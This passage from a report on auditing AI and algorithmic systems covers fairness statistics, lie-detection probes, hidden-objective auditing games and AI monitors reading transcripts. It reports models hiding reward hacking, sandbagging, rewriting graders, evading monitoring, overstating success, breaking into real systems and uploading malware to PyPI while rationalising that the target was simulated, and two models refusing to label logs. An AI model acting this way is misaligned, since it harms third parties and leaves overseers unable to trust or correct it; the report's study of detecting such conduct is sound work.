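| Manipulated answers | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
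| Lie detection | Whether a language model's reply is a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

#### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap is the size of the difference between two groups' average predictions. If a tool approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. A probe that estimates 0.11 has an error of 0.04. The mean absolute error is the average size of these errors across all test cases, so lower is better.

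More data cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the amount of data. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is the difference between two groups' average model outputs, so an auditor needs only those outputs to measure it. The main obstacle is sampling error. If a tool approves about half the applicants in each group, the typical error in the measured difference is about 50 percentage points with two applicants per group and about 10 with 50 per group. Looking inside the tool does little to reduce this error.

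#### Detecting manipulated answers

In the next task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different one. To make the swap hard to spot, the substitute is a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. In the hiring example, the vendor's test page would quietly return another applicant's result.

They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

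When the probe saw only the model's yes or no, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" alone reveals nothing about the input that produced it, so the probe could recognise a false one only if it already had the correct answer to compare it with.

Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, while the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it preserves input details that later layers discard. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the answer alone.

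These average gains add up to an AUROC of about 0.69, better than guessing but far from proof. The experiment also assumed that the developer swapped the input and then passed on the real internal values for the substitute. A determined developer might try to fake those values too, though that would be harder. Still, the result shows that the guarantee in Cen's earlier paper fails when an auditee controls the answers and is willing to cheat, and no number of extra queries made up for the missing access.

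#### Detecting lies

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models and an existing collection of their replies. The model first receives hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive, and then a user asks it whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input includes the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

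The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so adding one layer helped slightly more than using thirty times as much data. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score rose to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

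The value of access varied a good deal between models. Using text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from Mistral. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. The Mistral model was also the only one where more data could make up for missing layers. A regulator that based an access rule on one model could easily set the wrong rule for another.

The researchers then tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In one, the model falsely denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In another, it contradicts its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kinds of lies they were trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. On one of the new kinds, they did no better than chance.

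A likely reason is that the probe learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive in the hidden layer. A model that lies for another reason may not leave the same traces. More transcripts usually made the probe slightly worse, probably by fitting it more closely to the lies it had already seen. Access is therefore very useful when an auditor has good examples of the behaviour they are looking for, and much less so when they don't.

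#### Limits of the experiment

The fairness and manipulation tasks used synthetic data and tiny classifiers with five inputs each. A real hiring tool is far more complicated. The lie detection task used full-sized language models, but only four, and tested them on a benchmark rather than in ordinary use.

The simulated auditors also had help that real ones lack. The researchers trained the probes for classifiers on about a thousand other models whose true gaps or manipulated answers they knew. But unlike human auditors, the simulated ones couldn't choose their next query based on the last answer, read documents or question staff. Goyal and colleagues describe the auditors' scores as a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The gains may differ in size in other audits, but the reasons for them probably still apply, especially that an auditor can't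 detect a well-chosen substitution from answers alone.

### Data that misleads

Goyal and colleagues varied the amount of data an auditor had, but not its quality. Real auditees often remove columns, release a small sample or alter records to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how these practices affect a fairness audit.

The researchers trained one model to predict who would reoffend, using records of about 26,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and another to predict who had public health insurance, using records of about 222,000 people on low incomes in New York. They then compared an audit using complete records with audits using poorer data to see whether the auditor would still reach the right conclusion about racial disparities.

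| What the auditor receives | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|
| Counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with random noise to protect privacy | Reliable, unless the noise is very heavy or the sample is small |
| Fewer than about 1,000 individual records | Unreliable, and may point to the wrong group |
| Records without some of the model's most important inputs | Tends to hide large disparities |
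| Records with more missing values for the disadvantaged group | Can exaggerate a small disparity and shrink a large one |
| Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones | Hides or understates disparities |
| Real records without the model's predictions | Workable if the auditor can rebuild the model and has more data |

An auditor can learn more from noisy totals than from detailed records. The noise came from differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to tell whether any particular person is in the data. A setting called epsilon controls the amount of noise, and each count is typically off by about 1/epsilon people. At an epsilon of 0.5, a count is off by around two people, which hardly matters when the groups contain hundreds. At 0.05, it is off by around 20, which Zaccour and colleagues found was still acceptable with more than 5,000 records but not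 with 1,000.

Small samples caused more problems. In one test, the model put Black parolees at a slight disadvantage, with a true difference of 7 percentage points. The disadvantage appeared reversed in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in a quarter of samples of 500.

Synthetic data was worse, because using more of it would not fix the problem. All four generators the researchers tried understated disparities, and one made every model look fair, including models the researchers had altered to be extremely unfair. These generators learn the broad patterns in a dataset and tend to smooth away unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. New York's rules let auditors of hiring tools use artificial test data when there are too few real applicants. If an auditor produced that data with one of these generators, a biased tool could pass the audit.

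Totals can also be enough to support a legal case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The Institute had only counts of past decisions for each group, and could not see the algorithm's inputs or query it. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

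The simulations covered one of the simplest kinds of audit, a comparison of a model's yes-or-no answers for two groups. They also assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race. The hiring tool's auditor would know less, because so many forms were blank. Totals also can't show what caused a disparity. To find the cause, an auditor would need at least individual records.

### Searching for a hidden objective

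In a fairness audit, the auditor at least knows what to measure. In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested what happens when auditors have to find out for themselves what is wrong with a model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model and describe this "auditing game" in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to exploit quirks in a reward model, for instance by adding film recommendations to unrelated answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The team that failed could only query the model, while a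 team that also had its weights and training data succeeded, according to Goyal and colleagues.

This often-cited evidence for white-box access is a single failure by one team. The successful auditors also had two advantages, access to the weights and access to the training data. If they found the answer mainly by searching the training data, the game supports giving auditors records of how a company built its model, but is little evidence for giving them the weights.

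The replication, published in December 2025, used a different underlying model and did not repeat the contest between human teams. The researchers tried several ways to get the model to reveal its objective through its outputs. After the model's final training, almost none worked, even when the program asking the questions already knew the objective. But the researchers found a feature inside the model, meaning a recurring pattern of activity, that became active when the model exploited the quirks. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether an auditor who came across it would have worked out what it meant.

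An AI agent playing the original game had similar trouble. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and inspecting the model's internal workings. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The model and the tools were the same, so the improvement came from a better way of investigating.

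AuditBench tested far more models, and its results favour black-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. No tool that inspected or altered the model's internals did as well.

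Tools for looking inside a model helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models trained more thoroughly to conceal their behaviour, the agent did slightly worse when it had the tools. It often had the right clue but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool showed the agent that the model was representing something about competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

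AuditBench doesn't show that the access ordinary customers have is enough. Its best black-box tools bypassed the chat format or wrote the beginning of the model's reply, which many commercial products don't allow. A stronger auditing agent might also make better use of internal evidence than the one it used, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by late 2026 standards.

Deeper access does not guarantee success for human auditors either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to find which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified one model correctly using black-box methods and some internal evidence, and two when it could also train the models.

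### What "enough" can mean

These results make it unlikely that one level of access could suit every audit, since how much is enough depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. An auditor could compare the hiring tool's selection rates using either a table of last year's applicants, counted by group and outcome, or Cen and Alur's minimum access with a realistic set of applicants to submit. To find out why women were scoring lower, the auditor would need individual records and the vendor's account of how it trained the tool. To say with any confidence that the tool has no hidden fault, the auditor would need even more access, and the auditing games suggest that even full access might not be enough with current methods.

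How much access is enough also depends on the standard of proof. A lie detector with an AUROC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 10% of honest replies. Suppose an auditor runs it on 10,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. It would catch 90 of the lies and also flag 990 honest replies. That would help a lot in deciding which conversations to read, but a regulator could hardly fine a company because the detector flagged one of its model's answers.

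Finally, how much access is enough depends on how far the auditor trusts the vendor. An auditor who trusts the vendor can accept results from its test page and focus on getting a larger, more representative sample. If the auditor suspects that the page returns doctored results, a larger sample from the same page won't show whether they are right. They would have to run the tool on a machine the vendor doesn't control, or compare the page's results with the decisions that real applicants received.

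## Understanding: making sense of what has been disclosed

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool gives in and hands over everything: two years of scores, the training records, and a copy of the tool that the auditor can run on their own machine. The auditor sees that one applicant got a 62. That score alone doesn't show whether the tool puts applicants at a disadvantage because of their sex or race, which is the audit question. Understanding the score means being able to say what it shows about that question.

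Understanding is different from access, which the auditor now has, and from explainability, a system's ability to explain its own outputs. The tool might print "strong retail experience" next to the 62, but the auditor would still have to make sense of that explanation, which may be wrong. An auditor also doesn't need such an explanation to compare selection rates.

### Missing context

The auditor needs to know the cut-off to interpret the scores. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied. At a cut-off of 60, 450 women and 500 men get through, so the women's rate is 90% of the men's and passes the four-fifths rule. At a cut-off of 70, 150 women and 250 men get through, so the figure falls to 60% and fails the rule. If the chain's managers changed the cut-off from time to time and nobody recorded the changes, the auditor can't tell which result occurred, even with every score.

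Undocumented versions can be just as misleading. Suppose the vendor replaced the tool halfway through the two years. The old version let through 20% of applicants and the new one 40%, each at the same rate for men and women. If 800 of the women applied under the old version and 800 of the men under the new one, then 24% of women and 36% of men got through overall. An auditor who didn't know about the change would report a ratio of 67% and attribute the gap to the tool, though neither version caused it.

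Audit findings also become less useful as new versions of a system replace old ones. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after its main reference study. The researchers struggled to reproduce the earlier work and found that some of the platform's behaviour had changed.

Auditors also need to know a system's intended use. A vendor may have built its score to predict whether a new manager will stay for a year, while the chain treats it as a measure of how well they will manage. Unless someone recorded the purpose, the auditor can't tell whether a low score for a good manager is an error.

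Developers can record much of this in standard documents, such as datasheets, which describe where a data set came from, and model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. But developers can only record what they know. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the test environments. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website.

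A reviewer who trusted the instructions in those transcripts (the logs of what a model wrote and did) could have mistaken the attacks for a good performance in a harmless exercise. Better record-keeping at either company would probably not have helped, because neither knew about the connection until Anthropic looked for it.

### Systems with several owners

The fault in those exercises was in the connection between one company's model and another company's test environment. Aviation auditors have checked connections of this kind since the 1960s. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how such checks failed at Boeing. The company updated the control software of the 737 MAX 8 without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to handle the resulting errors. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

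Davis and colleagues call the equivalent for AI a system integration audit, and they wanted to know how far AI auditors do it. In November 2024 they searched six databases for papers on auditing AI and added others from their own collection, which gave 4,259 documents in total. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, reviewers voted on each title and abstract and discussed any disagreements. They ended up with 58 documents on how the parts of a system work together.

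Davis and colleagues found three places where auditors look for integration faults, and the hiring example has all three. The first is inside the tool, where answers from the online questionnaire have to reach the scoring model in the right format. The second is between the tool and its surroundings, including recruiters who may not follow its ranking. The third is between the tool and any other AI system it depends on. For instance, the vendor might pay an AI developer for a language model that summarises each CV before the tool scores it, and the auditor would then have to deal with three companies.

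The literature was weakest on this last kind of connection. Audits that covered it tended to examine the developer's model and the finished product separately, and the companies behind them rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other. Only about 15 of the 58 documents described a direct role for outside suppliers. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, partners had supplied some of the models and training data, which limited what both the company and its auditors could check.

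Few of the documents measured anything specific to integration. Six assessed whether parts were compatible, five assessed whether a process had all the pieces it needed, and four assessed who had authority over decisions. Some used a model's accuracy to measure the whole system's performance. For example, one study meant to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer reported only how well the models classified images. An auditor of the hiring tool could make the same mistake by testing the scoring model on clean CVs when in practice it receives another model's summaries.

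These counts describe published research better than they describe practice. About 38 of the 58 documents proposed or discussed a method instead of applying one. The search favoured academic work, so it could easily have missed audits by companies and community groups. Because AI auditors rarely use the term "system integration", the reviewers had to judge which papers were about it.

### Explanations that mislead

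An auditor who can't work out what a system is doing may want to rely on the system's own explanation. TikTok gives users explanations for many of the videos it recommends. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested these explanations with automated accounts. Because they controlled the accounts, they knew exactly what each one had done and could compare this with the reasons TikTok gave.

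The explanations always included generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. Many of the personal reasons were false. One account had never commented on anything, but the explanation given for 34% of the videos it received was that it had commented on similar videos.

Someone who comments now and then would probably have found that explanation plausible. This makes it hard to audit a feed by reading its explanations. An auditor who finds thousands of TikTok explanations that mention comments must know that the explanations are accurate before concluding that comments affect recommendations. But to establish that, they would already need to know how the feed works. Mousavi and colleagues avoided this circularity by using evidence that didn't come from TikTok, their own record of what the account had done.

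Their result shows that many explanations were wrong, but it doesn't show why TikTok chose those videos. To find out, an auditor has to change one thing at a time and see how the feed changes. Researchers have mostly done this on TikTok's website, although *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduced a method for testing the mobile app. Some users doubt that the app's "Not Interested" button works as intended, and an auditor can check this only by pressing it and seeing which videos appear next.

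Anthropic had a similar problem with the hacking exercises. Its July report said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, which is what the models had written in their chains of thought. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

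By then it had run experiments on the most worrying case, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called something a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

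The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This suggests that what the model wrote about its surroundings had little to do with what it did, although telling it outright that it was on the live internet did stop it from uploading the package by the route it had planned.

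Anthropic's revised account is that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. This account is better supported because it doesn't rely only on the model's own explanation, but it is still uncertain. Anthropic used other AI models to grade many of the results, could not check all the grades by hand, and warns that one of its tools for describing a model's internal activity can produce fabricated descriptions.

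### More evidence than anyone can read

Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Nobody could have read that much text in that time, and some runs involved more than 30 hours of work by the model, so the company used AI agents to search the transcripts.

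In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the first search had missed. The models in those runs had also had internet access, and one of the transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

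In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token.

The missed transcripts appear to have been outside the original 141,006, since Anthropic had to scan them separately. If so, an auditor could have received all of the original runs, read them without a mistake, and reported only three incidents, because nothing in those files would have pointed to a fourth. Anthropic had been wrong about which of its own records were relevant. It doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, since it found and published the fourth incident itself. But an auditor who lets the company being audited select the evidence will repeat errors like this without knowing it.

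A review based on a company's own report, like the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, depends even more on the company's judgment, because the company both chose and interpreted the evidence. METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents partly addresses this by covering transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and allowing staff to share confidential information.

Financial auditors have a standard way to look for missing records. They start from something the company didn't prepare for the audit, such as a supplier's delivery notes, and check that each item appears in the accounts. An AI auditor could ask for the log of computing jobs and check that every job has a transcript.

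Auditors avoid this problem in tests they run themselves, because they hold the whole record. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking exercise it ran with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute reported that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute could give the total number of runs as well as the number of bad ones, which an auditor who sees only a selection of runs can't do.

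### Using AI to read the evidence

People can't read millions of transcripts, so auditors increasingly give the job to AI models. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well the models do it. They used logs that METR had collected from AI agents working on test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour, and five models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, tried to identify the same cases.

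The best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do), with the threshold set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent logs. In one case of reward hacking that they all caught, an agent had rewritten the function that graded its work so that every answer passed.

In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. Real sandbagging may look different, so the results may not carry over to it, just as lie detectors fail on new kinds of lies. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs.

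Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but aren't yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. If an AI reader wrongly flagged 5% of the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second stage, it would produce about 460,000 false alarms. A person checking one a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly a thousand working days.

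Estimating how common the behaviour is takes much less work, because the auditor can correct for the reader's errors without knowing which transcripts it got wrong. Suppose a reader catches 80% of bad transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6.5% of the whole set. The true share of bad transcripts is then (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, and severe overstatement of success in about the same share.

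The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the reader actually flags 6% of the good transcripts in this set, the same calculation gives 0.7% instead of 2%. An auditor therefore needs people to label a sample from the record being audited, and can't rely on error rates from someone else's benchmark.

Some errors are also much worse than random ones. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor with this weakness will tend to miss the cases in which a model has rationalised its behaviour most thoroughly. Semafor reported that one of METR's AI analysts in the OpenAI investigation made a similar mistake when it counted approval from the agents' own message board in an attacker's favour.

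Training can make AI auditors better or worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded a model for investigating models with hidden behaviours. At first it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared pairs of investigations, and it had to include models without hidden behaviours to keep false positives low. A small model trained this way matched a much larger one.

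#### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

A machine-written audit report can also reach the right answer while citing unrelated evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this. An AI model received a passage from a law or policy on AI and had to report what the passage required, citing evidence for each finding. Pairing each of 60 passages with ten versions of the evidence produced 600 reports.

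Some versions contained notes and quotations from the passage. Others contained internal evidence, meaning readings from inside a second model as it processed the passage. One example is a label indicating that a pattern associated with transparency had become active. In one version, the internal evidence belonged to a different passage, and the model writing the report wasn't told.

Five reviewers checked the reports. They wrote their own account of each passage before seeing any reports, then scored the reports for four of the ten versions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except for misuse of evidence, where lower is better.

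| Evidence supplied | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and quotations from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 reports written with another passage's evidence, 39 were largely correct but badly misused that evidence. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The report on one Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms was partly right about the law but supported its findings with readings about transparency from another case. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right could easily have approved it.

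Counting citations wouldn't have helped either. Reports with the right internal evidence cited 10.13 items on average, and reports with the wrong evidence cited 9.65. Those based on the passage alone cited 3.87 but were better tied to the text.

The experiment is a better test of careless citation than of internal evidence. The passage contained everything the report needed, so readings from another model had little to add. The model that wrote the reports had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have detected the mismatch. The version with both kinds of evidence was the most useful, but it contained far more items, so its advantage may have come from quantity. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. An auditor who plans to use an AI model can easily borrow the method by adding some evidence from another case and checking whether the model flags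 it.

### What expertise can and can't fix

Skilled staff make a large difference to some of these difficulties, but not all. Someone who has worked in recruitment will ask about the cut-off on the first day. A trained researcher will test TikTok's explanations before accepting them, and a statistician will know to have people label a sample before trusting an AI reader's totals.

Audits often need several kinds of skill at once. Davis and colleagues quote an account of auditing radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist sit together for hours to read every case the system got wrong. Both are needed, because the radiologist knows what the scan shows and the data scientist knows how the software might have misread it.

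But even an expert cannot recover a cut-off that nobody recorded. An expert may suspect sooner that transcripts are missing, or that a supplier has changed its language model, but still has to get someone to produce the records.

Anthropic's investigation shows how much experts can explain when they have plentiful records. Its staff had built the models and could examine their internal activity and training data. Their first explanation was still wrong, partly, they said, because they wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. They reached a better explanation after several more weeks, using a wider range of methods, but still could not find a single root cause for Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning. An outside auditor with the same evidence might well have got no further.

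Gaps that skilled staff can't fill have to be dealt with before the audit starts, and before the applicants concerned are assessed. The retail chain could log every change to its cut-off, with the date and the version of the tool in use. Its contract with the vendor could also require the language model's supplier to give notice of changes and answer an auditor's questions.

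## Proving that a system has a fault

Suppose the retail chain did log every change, so the auditor knows which version of the hiring tool scored each applicant and what the cut-off was at the time. Everything the chain and the vendor have handed over is information. The part that is relevant to a particular claim is evidence, and whether it amounts to proof depends on who must decide. The chain's head of recruitment might drop the tool on a strong suspicion, while a regulator would want more evidence before imposing a fine.

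One example is enough to prove some faults. If a travel site declares that it lists flights by price, an auditor who finds a more expensive flight listed above a cheaper one has proved the breach, and can simply show the search and its result (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022, *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*). But if the site promises only to rank flights by "relevance", the auditor has to collect many searches, build a model that imitates the ranking, and draw conclusions from that model. The company can then reply that the model is wrong.

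A claim about sex bias in hiring usually needs many examples too, because the auditor has to compare how often men and women get through, and those rates can differ by chance.

### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur set out how an auditor can deal with chance as statisticians do, by testing a hypothesis. The auditor first writes the requirement as a quantity, *g*, that is zero or less when the system complies. If women have the lower selection rate, *g* for the four-fifths rule could be 0.8 times the men's rate, minus the women's rate.

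The auditor then chooses a null hypothesis, which is the assumption they keep unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the null is that *g* is zero or less, the auditor presumes that the tool complies. They can then wrongly find against a tool that complies (a false positive) or fail to catch one that doesn't (a false negative). The usual approach is to set a maximum false positive rate, often 5%, and then use the test that catches the most violations within that limit.

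The auditor also needs a statistical model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the evidence was generated. For the hiring tool, they might assume that last year's applicants are a random sample of the people who apply for such jobs. Nobody can calculate either error rate without such an assumption.

### The hiring tool's numbers

Suppose 30% of men and 24% of women get through. The ratio is 0.80, right at the edge of the four-fifths rule. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can take as the null hypothesis that the tool's true rates for men and women are equal, and calculate a z-score:

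z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The denominator is the gap that chance would typically produce. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur 5% of the time if the true rates were equal.

| | 200 men and 200 women | 1,000 men and 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got through | 60 men, 48 women | 300 men, 240 women |
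| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Typical gap from chance alone | 4.4 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |
| z-score | 1.35 | 3.02 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal | 18% | 0.25% |
| Chance that the test would detect a true gap of this size | 27% | 86% |
| 95% confidence interval for the true ratio | 0.58 to 1.11 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

The same gap in selection rates proves very little with 200 applicants in each group, but with 1,000 in each it is strong evidence that the tool selects women less often. The z-score passes 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 420 applicants per group, so a chain that released four months of records instead of a year's could easily keep a real fault below that threshold.

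The ratio of two groups' selection rates does not show whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated bias against men. Even the larger firm's z-score is about 1.6, below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

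In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 29.5% give a z-score of about 2.4, although few people would call that gap serious. The auditor therefore has to show that a difference is both unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter.

US agencies have never treated the ratio as decisive. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 2024) don't cover a ratio of exactly 0.80. A gap too small to break the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. Raghavan and Kim note that courts have mostly relied on significance tests, with cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%.

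The rule may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on liability for unequal outcomes are unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its four-fifths guidelines, effective January 2027. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that Congress wrote this kind of liability into law in 1991, so plaintiffs could still sue and would still need statistics.

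#### Testing many groups at once

New York's rules require auditors to report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so each audit involves many comparisons. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons of a fair tool, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a violation. Some of the New York audits with a result below 80% may have reported false positives of this kind, particularly where a group was small.

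A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a limit of 0.25% for each of the 20. The hiring tool's result with 1,000 applicants per group would be almost exactly at that limit. Cen and Alur add that auditors who reuse the same data in later audits lose the usual statistical guarantees, even if each test looks sound by itself.

### Who has to prove it

The choice of null hypothesis also determines who carries the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, missing data helps the company. Cen and Alur argue that New York's law, read this way, encourages employers to release as little historical data as they can, because it doesn't specify what period the data must cover.

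The auditor can reverse the presumption, so that the tool fails unless the evidence shows that it complies. If the requirement is four-fifths and the acceptable error rate is 5%, even a tool that let through exactly 30% of each sex would fail with 200 applicants in each group, because that sample is too small to rule out a true ratio slightly below 0.8. With 1,000 in each group, it would pass comfortably. This gives the chain a good reason to hand over more records.

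What an auditor presumes at the start can decide the verdict even when there is plenty of data. With 1,000 applicants in each group and an observed ratio of 0.80, the true ratio could plausibly be on either side of the four-fifths threshold. The data can't overturn either presumption, so an auditor who presumes that the tool meets the standard would clear it, while one who presumes that it falls short would condemn it on the same results.

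New York's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that a significance test can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm one. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and it is fair, collecting more data will produce a significant result only by chance.

The EEOC's guidelines contain a limited version of the reversed presumption. If an employer hasn't kept the required data on a hiring procedure, and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer that the procedure has an adverse impact.

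### When the two sides use different measures

A company can accept every number in an audit and still deny that its system has a fault. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The American news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with later arrests. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

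| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

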